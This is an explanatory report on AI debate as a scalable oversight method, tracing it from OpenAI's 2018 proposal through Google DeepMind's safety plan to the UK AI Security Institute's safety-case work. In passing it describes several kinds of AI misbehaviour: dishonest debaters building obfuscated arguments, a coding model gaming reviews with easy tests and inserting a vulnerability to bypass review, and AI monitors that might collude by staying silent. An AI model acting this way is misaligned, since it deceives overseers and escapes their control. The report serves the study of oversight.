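# Debate in the safety plans of Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute

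## What is AI debate, and what problem was it meant to solve?

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides who won. The verdict sets the reward used to train both systems. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published the idea in May 2018 while at OpenAI. Google DeepMind later made debate the main focus of its work on overseeing advanced AI, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sketched a safety case based on it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting.

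### When people cannot tell good answers from bad

Developers shape much of a model's behaviour by asking people to rate its outputs and rewarding the ones they prefer. This works only while the raters can recognise a good output. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's debate research in late 2019, compares the situation to paying a physicist according to how good her answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers that sound right. It also describes an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it resembled the right one in the flat video clip that the human evaluator saw. With chatbots, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), unreliable feedback can reward misleading information and sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

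*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. Others a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. On harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. One could train a second system to point out flaws, but the person may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, and then somebody has to criticise the criticism. The paper presents debate as the natural limit of this series.

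Scalable oversight is the problem of giving accurate feedback to AI systems whose work people cannot readily check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) emphasize making good use of limited human oversight, which is partly a matter of cost. Bowman and colleagues (2022) emphasize supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, where extra hours of human attention might not help. Debate is supposed to help with both problems.

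### The rules of the game

The simplest version of the 2018 proposal has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. One side's win is the other side's loss, which makes the game zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to raise its chance of winning.

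Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about the best place to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. A judge who stopped there would side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The debaters have followed a single line of disagreement to a fact the judge can assess, without listing everything relevant about beaches, prices and weather.

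This differs from a school debating contest in several ways. Nobody assigns a debater the false side. Catching one real flaw in the opponent's case is enough to win, even if the rest stands. The two debaters would normally be copies of one model, so that neither is stronger than the other. Debates happen mostly during training, and the finished system can just give its answer. A second model that has learned to predict human verdicts can judge most of the training debates, which saves people's time.

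A single transcript therefore proves rather little. Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's later debate experiments, told Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP that a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing side played well and raised the relevant criticisms. The hope is that a model will learn to do this after many rounds of being rewarded for winning.

### One path through a tree

The full justification for an answer is a tree of every point, every reply, every reply to the reply, and so on. For a hard question, the tree is far too large for anyone to read. A debate follows one path through it, and the proposal depends on that path being informative about the rest.

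Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go by playing against itself, can propose a move that no amateur can judge. To evaluate it, one can ask a second copy for the best reply, then the first copy for a reply to that, and so on until the game is over and a beginner can count the score. Whether the proposed move was good depends on the whole tree of possible games, but one game between strong players is decent evidence. A game between weak players is much weaker evidence, and the same is true of a debate between weak debaters.

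The path is informative because an opponent chose it to undermine the argument. If Bob has searched Alice's argument for its weakest point, and that point is sound, the judge has some reason to trust the parts that weren't debated. This works only if Bob can find the weak point and if exposing a falsehood is easier than defending it. The second condition is the paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

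Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. Their intuition comes from a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who cannot see it. Each player may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar cannot concede an eye, so he calls it a blade of grass. The honest player replies that there should then be green above or below the rectangle, and the liar has to invent another explanation that fits all his earlier ones. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that staff played this game informally and that the honest player tended to win. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance. OpenAI gave no win rates for these games.

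Irving and colleagues hoped three more things would be true if the central claim held. At equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing its strategy, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Ordinary training methods would find something close to that equilibrium. The resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures, so developers would have little reason to avoid debate.

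### What the theorem says

The paper also contains a theorem in which a computer program replaces the human judge. The program makes no mistakes and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only as a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, it can answer the questions in the class called P. If one AI gives it an answer and evidence to check, it can settle the questions in NP, a class that includes many puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. Each further round of reply and counter-reply extends the range of questions it can settle. If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially with the question's length, the debate can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

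A counting problem shows why debate is powerful. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 2 to the power 1,000, a number about 300 digits long. Nobody could check every candidate. Alice states a total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 1,000 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. That test is easy, and the judge's only other work is some addition and subtraction.

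All this assumes that the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. In the example, Alice has to know the true count and Bob has to know which half contains the lie. Real systems could not work out either for numbers of this size. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as only analogies and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They took the theorem to mean that, in principle, a weak judge could supervise systems as strong as training can make them.

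### The digit experiment

The paper's only measured results come from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a handful of pixels. Irving and colleagues trained it on randomly chosen non-black pixels, and with six of them it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them. If the image was a 5 and the liar claimed a 6, the liar might reveal pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. The honest debater could answer with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none.

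In one version, the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it. In the other, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, and could therefore change its claim during the game.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to change story | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate columns show the share of images on which the honest player won, averaged over who moved first. The headline rise from 59.4% to 88.9% compares slightly different tasks, because the judge chose among ten digits when working alone but between only two in the committed debates. The committed debates also helped the liar, because the experimenters tried all nine false digits and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded. In the middle column, the judge still chose among ten digits, and debate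 added 11 to 15 points. So the honest player had a real advantage in this game, and it grew considerably when the liar had to commit in advance.

It is unclear how far this result carries over to arguments in words. The judge and the debaters were all programs, and the debaters were not trained. They searched thousands of continuations per move, with full access to the judge, to approximate near-perfect play. They also had more information than the judge, whereas the proposal is about systems that think better than the judge. Every piece of evidence was true, which can't be guaranteed for claims made in words.

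### What the 2018 paper left open

Irving and colleagues only proposed debate in natural language, and spent several pages on ways it could fail. They worried first about the judge, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and may lose track of a long exchange about unfamiliar concepts even when each step can be checked. The theorem suggests that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' strength limits the outcome, but the paper has no evidence about whether people are above it. They considered an honest "we cannot tell" from the debaters acceptable, but thought a successful lie could be disastrous.

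They were also unsure about training. Two debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to catch lies for lack of practice, and then lose to a debater that started lying again. No theory guaranteed that self-play would converge on optimal play, and nobody knew whether near-optimal play would be honest. Training a model to debate might also leave it less capable than a rival developer's model trained without debate. They left some problems outside the proposal, including how a model behaves in situations unlike its training. They expected a complete solution to need other methods alongside debate, and they warned that training could be unsafe even if its end point was safe.

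### Obfuscated arguments

OpenAI next had people play the debaters. Barnes and colleagues used short, tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Debaters who understood the physics argued before judges who did not, and the team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates fell short of that target. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or shifted the meaning of their words, so the team changed the rules to stop them. The changes did not solve what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater can build a false argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find.

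*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an idealised case that can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. If the honest debater picks a step at random for the judge to check, the chance of picking the false one is 1 in 1,000, and the dishonest debater wins otherwise. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't improve these odds. A debater who knew where the flaw was could reach it in ten halvings, but one who doesn't know has to guess each time, so the chance of reaching it is still about 1 in 1,000. Checking 100 random steps would raise the chance to 1 in 10. To be certain of finding the flaw, the judge would have to read the whole argument, which debate was meant to make unnecessary.

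The judge can't safely distrust every long argument that the opponent says hides an error, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument of 1,000 steps. The two cases look nearly identical to the judge. In both, one debater vouches for the argument, the other says there is a mistake somewhere, and whatever step the judge inspects turns out to be correct. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives an everyday example, in which a programmer submits all the logic for a task as one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, and quite possibly neither the reviewer nor the programmer could say where.

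Researchers had known for some years that optimal play might require impossible amounts of computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people could create such situations on purpose, in ordinary language, for all the physics questions they had been studying. To do this, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. The evidence was informal. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works, and that others need not be convinced by what they had, although she herself was pessimistic.

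The assumption of unlimited computing power rules out this problem, since a debater with no limits would find the false step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hope had been "overly optimistic". With realistic debaters, they argued, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the honest debater has enough computing power to verify. This is a much smaller class than PSPACE, and later protocols, including the prover-estimator debate on which AISI's safety case relies, are attempts to recover part of the difference.

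## How did debate get from OpenAI to Google DeepMind and the British government?

Debate spread largely through Geoffrey Irving, who was first author of the 2018 proposal at OpenAI, then led a safety team at DeepMind, and started work for the British government in April 2024. About a year later, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an alignment team that used debate as its first worked example. But DeepMind continued its debate research after he left, and researchers at New York University (NYU) and the AI company Anthropic built their own version on the published work.

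### OpenAI's human debaters

Irving hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run debates between people. She had been research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist. According to Barnes and colleagues, the four main researchers in the second half of 2019 were Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving.

The researchers first planned to collect verdicts from workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and to measure whether debates made those verdicts more accurate. The workers tended to rush. The team then found smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters, but the debates were unreliable even when a judge spent about an hour on one. The researchers then stopped trying to measure small improvements. They held debates mostly among themselves, looked for tricks that let the dishonest debater win, and rewrote the rules to block each one.

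In the question about the floating ice with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the bubble in one part of the argument, and the ice alone in another. A judge who saw only one part at a time would miss the switch. The team therefore added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy can't tailor its answer to the later argument. If it picks a meaning at random, repeated questions expose a contradiction. If it always picks the same meaning, the honest debater can attack the part of the argument that needs the other. Software debaters are easy to copy, but with human debaters the team had to approximate the copies, for instance by having two people play each side.

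No rule change got rid of obfuscated arguments. When Barnes spoke to Filan in April 2021, she no longer worked on debate and Christiano was starting his own research organisation. She also described a kind of knowledge that debate handles badly. A model may rely on a hunch that worked well throughout training, but it can't defend the hunch to a judge because it has no memory of the thousands of examples behind it. She thought this problem needed a completely different approach, and Christiano had begun to work on one.

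These accounts cover what happened to the researchers but include no decision by OpenAI to end the project. The idea that it faded because its people moved on is therefore an inference, although a fairly safe one.

### Building parts at DeepMind

The date of Irving's own move is also uncertain. He was one of the main researchers in late 2019, but in their 2020 update Barnes and Christiano only thank him for comments and conversations. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) says he spent two years at OpenAI. He was certainly at DeepMind by May 2022, because he and Rohin Shah, another safety researcher there, were advertising for staff.

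Irving and Shah's advertisement for DeepMind describes two teams. The Alignment Team ran many small projects to generate ideas, while Irving's Scalable Alignment Team picked a few promising ideas and tried to make them work on the strongest models available. The Scalable Alignment Team summed up its approach as making AI critique itself, and gave debate as one example of how to help people supervise AI. Irving and Shah expected the full system to differ from pure debate in many ways. This was a looser commitment to debate than that of the 2018 paper, which proposed a specific game.

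The first question in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022) was what had happened to debate. Irving replied that he was still building up to it. He had not yet put together long debates with many rounds, and he thought most of the big uncertainties remained. His team had built some of the components. One was GopherCite, a language model that supports its answers with quotations. Facts that everyone already knows are of limited use in settling a debate, and quotations provide more evidence. In another project, one language model generated millions of questions to provoke bad answers from a second model.

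Irving had also changed his mind about the judge's role. By 2022 he thought it was obviously wrong to keep the judge silent until the verdict, because the judge needs to ask questions and state their current beliefs so that the debaters can correct a misunderstanding before it decides the outcome.

The case that people at DeepMind were working on debate in these years rests on Irving's word, in the interview and in the advertisement he co-wrote. DeepMind's publications from the period show little sign of such work. But Irving gave his account at the time, before interest in debate revived, which makes it more credible than one given later.

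Shah was another link between DeepMind and the earlier work. He already worked at DeepMind when he summarised the obfuscated arguments problem in the Alignment Newsletter issue *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*. He later became one of the leaders of the company's safety research.

### Debate comes back

There was little research on debate in the years just after 2020. Buhl and colleagues cite two papers from 2022, led by Alicia Parrish, that tested debate in settings where the judge had as much information as the debaters, or nearly as much. By 2023 language models could argue well enough that several groups studied debates between them directly.

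At NYU and Anthropic, Sam Bowman made debates between AIs, with a human moderator, his main approach to supervising models on subjects people don't fully understand. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this work, he called the agenda a "fork" of older ideas. He credited the 2018 paper, later work by Irving, Barnes and others, and his Anthropic collaborator Tamera Lanham, who had helped turn the ideas into a coherent plan. The NYU group also ran debates between people, and it hired half of the university's debate team to take part, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

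This is the best evidence that debate could spread through papers, but it is imperfect because the groups knew each other. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, runs Anthropic. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* thanks Irving and more than two dozen other people, including Ethan Perez, who had led the DeepMind project on provoking bad answers.

Meanwhile DeepMind, by then Google DeepMind, was producing new theory. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Irving left the company that December.

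### Google DeepMind without Irving

In June 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) described further research on what debate can achieve with limited computation. That August, Google DeepMind's safety researchers published a summary of their work since early 2023, which shows most clearly how the company organised the subject.

The AGI Safety & Alignment team had 30 to 50 members, depending on who counted as part of it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led it, with Legg as executive sponsor. Part of the team tested models for dangerous abilities and helped Google prepare for them. The rest worked on alignment, with subteams for subjects such as scalable oversight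 and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

One of the researchers' three "big bets" was amplified oversight, Google DeepMind's term for using AI to help people judge an output as well as they would if they fully understood the AI's reasons for it. All the work they reported under that heading was about debate. Some of it was theoretical, and they still wanted a protocol that required less computation from the honest side. The rest was a set of experiments, led by Zachary Kenton, in which existing language models debated without being trained to do so.

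The experiments had gone worse than the team hoped. When weak judges had the same information as the debaters, they were no more accurate after reading a debate than when answering alone. The team found only limited evidence that better debaters led to better verdicts, a condition they said must hold for debate to succeed in the long run. They thought the arguments were quite good and the judges were the problem. They planned to train model judges to behave more like human ones, and then to train the debaters.

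So debate still had a firm place at Google DeepMind eight months after its best-known advocate had left, despite weak results. But the August summary describes a research team's bets, not a promise by the company. The researchers said their three bets were not a systematic way of dealing with risk, and they were rewriting their overall approach.

### Irving's reasons for joining AISI

Ian Hogarth, who chaired AISI, announced Geoffrey Irving's appointment on 5 February 2024. In the institute's *third progress report*, Hogarth (2024) recalled that a potential recruit had once doubted the government would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". He introduced Irving as best known for debate, but mentioned debate only as part of Irving's biography. The institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, was mainly testing companies' new models for dangerous abilities. Hogarth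 also promised some foundational safety research but gave no details.

Irving gave his main reasons in *Why I joined AISI* (2024). He thought safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that every existing method had important milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it. He also thought the shortage of people, especially senior people, was even worse in technical work close to policy than in the rest of the field. All but one of the many people he asked thought AISI was the better option. He told Perrigo, who profiled him for *TIME*, that he turned to coordination because commercial pressure would make it hard for companies to put safety first even if they wanted to.

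A more personal reason was that safety research inside an AI company can also speed up AI. In 2022 he told Filan that this was a fair criticism of his work and that he had chosen to accept the trade-off. Two years later he still believed the arguments for such work were often right, but he had found them "uneasy to live in day to day", and the new job was a relief.

Irving had seen his move to the institute as setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy, he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) as he prepared to leave. He was not trying to bring debate into government. He had assumed that most of the research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, which have the newest models and the most computing power. He now called this "a bad take". Some research does go most smoothly inside a company, such as work that needs full access to the internals of the newest models. But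 people there can come to treat that research as the important part of the field, and he blamed habit, company culture and some groupthink for the narrow range of their work.

### From safety cases to an alignment team

Debate reached AISI's research through safety cases. Before accepting the job, Irving asked what he would work on, since others were already covering evaluations. When asked for his own ideas, he filled a whiteboard with topics. Soon after he arrived, he helped start a Safety Case Team. At first, he spent about 80% of his time as a technical adviser on narrow work of this kind.

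Anyone writing a safety case has to say which evidence would justify trusting a particular method, so the team needed to look at many methods. When AISI described the programme in 2024, it had partners working on interpretability and on AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that means to cause it. AISI mentioned debate, which would soon become a priority, only briefly in a list of scalable oversight methods, and said nobody knew whether those methods would work on superhuman systems.

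AISI later split the Safety Case Team into several teams. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that it did so because different risks call for different work. The institute could try to break defences that companies had already deployed, but it had much less to test for problems that had yet to appear. One result of the split was an alignment team. Its founding date is unclear, but the AI Security Institute's *Research Manager* (2025) advertisement, posted in May 2025, calls it new and says that Irving led its research. The successful applicant would manage complexity theorists and game theorists as well as machine-learning researchers, a mix that suits the mathematical side of debate.

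In the same month AISI set out the team's agenda, with debate as its worked example. The team said it was starting with honesty because deception is involved in many routes to disaster and because honesty is easier to define than most other goals. It named debate as one of several existing research programmes with roughly that aim, but did not explain why it took up debate first. Irving's presence is the obvious explanation, though the evidence for it is circumstantial.

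### Who wrote the papers

If the agenda travelled with a few people, the same names should turn up at each institution.

| Institution | Work | Authors or main researchers | Irving among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Original proposal, 2018 | Irving, Christiano and Amodei | Yes |
| OpenAI | Human debates, 2019 | Barnes, Christiano, Ouyang and Irving | Yes |
| OpenAI | Obfuscated arguments, 2020 | Barnes and Christiano | No |
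| Google DeepMind | Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Debates between language models, 2024 | Kenton and colleagues | No |
| AISI | Safety case sketch, 2025 | Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving | Yes |
| AISI and Google DeepMind | Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues | Yes |

Irving worked on five of the seven papers in the table, and he is the only person who appears at all three institutions. The case that debate spread through him is strong for AISI, where he ran the team and co-wrote both papers. It is weaker for Google DeepMind, because Kenton's experiments came out after Irving had left. It fails for NYU and Anthropic, which are not in the table, because Bowman and Lanham drew up the agenda there.

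Authorship also can't show what would have happened without Irving. Google DeepMind employed other people who knew the debate literature, and it might have returned to the subject once its models could argue. The table does show that the two institutions' programmes never fully separated. AISI lists the prover-estimator paper among its own research, but the first author, Jonah Brown-Cohen, had worked on the same problem with Irving at Google DeepMind.

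## What part does debate play in Google DeepMind's safety plan?

Debate is the method Google DeepMind favours for judging whether an advanced AI's output is good or bad. Its safety plan uses other methods to turn those judgements into a safe system, and includes further safeguards in case that fails. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out the plan. Its 30 authors include Jonah Brown-Cohen and Zachary Kenton, who had led much of the company's recent research on debate. About seven of the 108 pages in the main text cover amplified oversight, the group of methods that includes debate.

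The paper describes its approach as exploratory, a roadmap with many open problems. It considers only harms large enough to do significant damage to humanity, and it focuses on AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It concentrates on two sources of such harm, misuse and misalignment. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI to do damage, and the remedies are mostly security, restricted access and tests for dangerous abilities. Debate is part of the work on misalignment, in which an AI knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend.

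### From informed oversight to amplified oversight

The plan assumes that AI progress will not stop when systems match the best people. Chess programs passed that point long ago. In 2024 the best one had a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, so its expected score against a player with that record rating is about 98.8%. Shah and colleagues looked for a principled reason why general AI should stop at the human level and found none. If they are right, human raters will eventually face outputs they cannot assess alone. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company's public summary of the plan, gives the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo program played in a game of Go. Even experts did not realise at the time how good the move was.

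The paper's ideal of adequate supervision for such a system is informed oversight. An overseer could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI knew when it produced its outputs and were always right to endorse those outputs. If an AI proposed a plan that it knew had harmful side effects, an informed overseer would also know about them and reject the plan.

Shah and colleagues use "knew" broadly to cover any information present in the system or its training. This includes a bias that the AI could never put into words but that researchers could detect in its internal activity. It does not include facts that the AI never had. If an AI makes a joke about death and nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral, the joke is a mistake, not misalignment. Informed oversight would also miss a newly designed chemical whose destructive properties the AI had not foreseen.

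Amplified oversight applies the same ideal to one input-output pair at a time. It aims for a person's feedback on that pair to be as good as if they understood all the AI's reasons for the output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision. No real person meets either condition, so researchers still have to find a procedure that produces feedback close to this ideal.

Debate is the paper's main example of such a procedure. Suppose an AI has written a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that it does what the clients wanted, and training would require ratings of many contracts like it. A second AI, trained to find flaws, could point to a few lines, and a person could quickly decide whether those lines defeat the contract's purpose.

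The example shows how debate saves time, but it is an easy case because there is only one round of criticism and the flaw fits in a few lines. In a harder case, two clauses 2,000 pages apart might be harmless separately but ruin the deal together, and the second AI would have to explain how they interact.

### What happens to the verdict

Under the plan, the developer uses verdicts to train the model, probably by reinforcement learning, to make it more likely to produce work that survives scrutiny. This training is needed because a verdict on one contract does not by itself make the next one safe.

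Careful oversight of this kind takes too many resources to apply to every output. AI models that need fewer resources would therefore learn to approximate it, or follow written instructions for doing so, and rate far more outputs than people could. The paper calls these models judges too, although they may rate an output without a debate. They will make more errors than the careful process, so they need to detect when a rating is uncertain and refer the case to a better overseer.

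With the cheaper models, the developer can also train on a wider range of situations. Shah and colleagues expect expensive oversight to keep a model from doing harm in the average case, but not to prevent rare failures in unfamiliar circumstances. They want to search for inputs that might make the model behave badly and train it on those too. They call this robust training.

Similar models would monitor the system once it was in use. They would let harmless outputs through and send suspicious or unclear ones to slower, more capable monitors, which could include a debate. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors expected debates at this stage to serve as audits, so an agent would not have to pause while two models debated its last step.

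The plan's second line of defence is designed for the case where training has failed and the model is misaligned. The developer treats the model like an employee who may be working against the company, limiting its access, logging what it does and confining it to a secure environment. Monitoring matters most in this case, but it is also harder to trust, because an AI monitor might itself be misaligned and choose not to report what it sees. Google DeepMind suggests using older or weaker models that the developer already trusts, and testing monitors with planted examples of bad behaviour. It thinks testing should work well against collusion, since a monitor that stayed silent only half the time would probably still expose the other model.

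A reader in the same discussion doubted that developers have any fully aligned older model to start from, and expected each generation to be no better aligned than the one before. The author replied that alignment could get better or worse from one generation to the next, because a more capable model is also better at finding the inputs on which its successor might misbehave. Neither offered evidence, and debate does not settle the question.

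### Flawed rewards and bad generalisation

Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to two sources. One is specification gaming, in which the developer's reward or training data encourages the wrong behaviour. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which the model learns an unintended goal that fits all its training but leads to different behaviour in new situations. They propose amplified oversight, which includes debate, to address specification gaming.

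One of their scenarios involves both. A company trains an AI to write code and rewards it according to how many of its changes go into use after human programmers review them. The AI learns to take shortcuts when the reviewers are unlikely to notice, such as writing tests that are easy to pass. The company later gives it more permissions and less supervision. The AI then submits a change containing a vulnerability that lets it release further code without review.

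Debate could help with the easy tests. A second copy of the model would win the debate by pointing them out, the reviewers would reject the change, and the model would no longer be rewarded for the shortcut. But if debate worked so well that the reviewers caught every fault during training, a model whose goal is to write good code and a model whose goal is only to get its changes accepted would behave the same way and earn the same rewards. The difference would show only after the company relaxed its supervision.

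How much it helps to solve specification gaming alone depends on how serious misgeneralisation is. Shah and colleagues consider specification gaming very common and hard to avoid. They are much less sure that misgeneralisation will give models harmful long-term goals, which they rate anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. They had seen models learn unintended goals, but not yet long-term ones.

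Google DeepMind also has a method for preventing specification gaming that doesn't depend on detecting it. Rob Wiblin interviewed Rohin Shah, the paper's lead author, on 4 December 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In the transcript, *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah describes how a model might write easy tests and then write poor code that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards both the tests and the code when the code passes. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) instead rewards the tests only for how useful an overseer expects them to be, so the code's later success can't reinforce writing easy tests, even if the overseer would never have spotted the trick.

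Debate, by contrast, has to enable the overseer to spot it. But MONA also prevents the model from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Shah suggests that debate could reduce this limitation by helping the overseer predict what a step will lead to, so the two methods may work better together.

### Why the company chose debate

Shah and colleagues plan to focus their work "most heavily on debate" for two reasons. First, debate's theoretical properties allow researchers to study parts of the problem before superhuman AI exists. Second, language models can now argue in ordinary language, so researchers can test how debate works in practice.

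The paper compares debate mainly with weak-to-strong generalisation, which Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2023. Suppose a person rates complicated contracts and gets a tenth of them wrong. Debate is meant to reduce the number of errors. With weak-to-strong generalisation, developers keep the flawed ratings and change the model's design or training, hoping that it will learn what the person was trying to judge without copying the errors. But nobody has a good theory of which changes would achieve this, so a developer could not be confident that the model was correctly rating contracts too hard for anyone to check.

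Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about improving the ratings than about controlling generalisation well enough to rely on it. They attribute this to their belief about debate's theoretical properties. This is a modest case for debate, since it ranks debate above one alternative and relies on theory when the experiments they reviewed had given mixed results. Better ratings also wouldn't remove the generalisation problem, because even perfect ratings in training don't determine what the model will do elsewhere. But robust training would at least start from correct ratings, and generalising correctly from those seems easier than from wrong ones.

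The plan treats the arrival of powerful AI by 2030 as plausible, so it also favors "anytime" methods, which a developer can quickly add to its current training process if the need arises. It leaves out more basic research that might offer greater safety but take many years, although it says others should pursue it.

Debate only partly meets this requirement. It uses the language models and reinforcement learning that companies already have, but the models would have to learn a game with many turns and an extremely complex range of strategies, and the judge's task is harder than ordinary rating. According to Shah and colleagues, people reason well enough to judge debates but have limited patience and attention, while AI judges may need a lot of extra training. So in April 2025 debate was still a research programme. It could fit into existing training, but a company could not yet rely on deploying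 it quickly in an emergency.

### Debate and the four kinds of safety case

The plan is also supposed to produce safety cases. Shah and colleagues list four kinds of argument a developer might use to show that a system is not dangerously misaligned.

| Kind of safety case | What the developer argues | Main difficulty | Possible use of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause severe harm even if it tried | More capable models will outgrow the argument | None |
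| Supervision, or control | The developer would notice harmful outputs and prevent the harm | AI monitors might collude with the system they watch | Helping people and monitors assess difficult outputs |
| Incentives | The training process led the AI to pursue the intended goal | The AI may meet situations unlike its training | Making the training reward more accurate |
| Understanding | Analysis of the finished model shows that it produces only safe outputs | Researchers are far from understanding models this well | None directly |

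The paper does not assign debate to a single kind of safety case, so the last column is inferred from the uses it describes. Debate in training fits the incentives argument best, because its purpose is to stop dishonest or harmful answers from earning rewards. It could also support a supervision argument. Shah and colleagues note that people can usually recognise unsafe outputs from current systems, but may need amplified oversight to recognise those from future ones. They separate supervision during training from monitoring during use because the two support different safety cases, even when the methods are similar.

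The paper's detailed discussion of safety cases presents only inability and control as concrete options. It places arguments about training incentives among more speculative ideas that need substantial further research. According to the paper, evidence about training incentives could make a developer more confident and less reliant on other arguments, but might not make a complete case. The main reason is goal misgeneralisation, since a developer can't easily show that training covered every kind of situation the AI will meet. Debate therefore fits most naturally into a kind of argument that Google DeepMind did not yet know how to complete, and that AISI's sketch attempts to complete.

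### Knowledge that an AI can't explain

Shah and colleagues admit several weaknesses in debate. People may be biased even about the simple questions that a debate leaves them to decide, and the suggested remedy, modelling human biases and correcting for them, is itself an ambitious research project. They also list obfuscated arguments among the unsolved problems, and say that debate will fail at its purpose if an honest debater can't feasibly answer arguments made in bad faith.

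Beth Barnes described another weakness of debate in 2021, which is that a model can't defend its hunches to a judge. Shah and colleagues extend this worry to concepts that have no short description. They agree that amplified oversight should take such reasons into account, but they don't explain how debate could do so.

The definition of informed oversight covers everything in the system, including what the AI cannot express, but a debate can use only what the debaters manage to say. If an AI has a sound hunch that a contract will cause trouble, its opponent may have the same hunch and be no better at explaining it. The judge must then either ignore the hunch and lose useful knowledge, or accept a claim without an argument. Interpretability might one day show an overseer the AI's reasons directly, but the paper describes the field as too immature for that.

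### Can today's models tell us anything?

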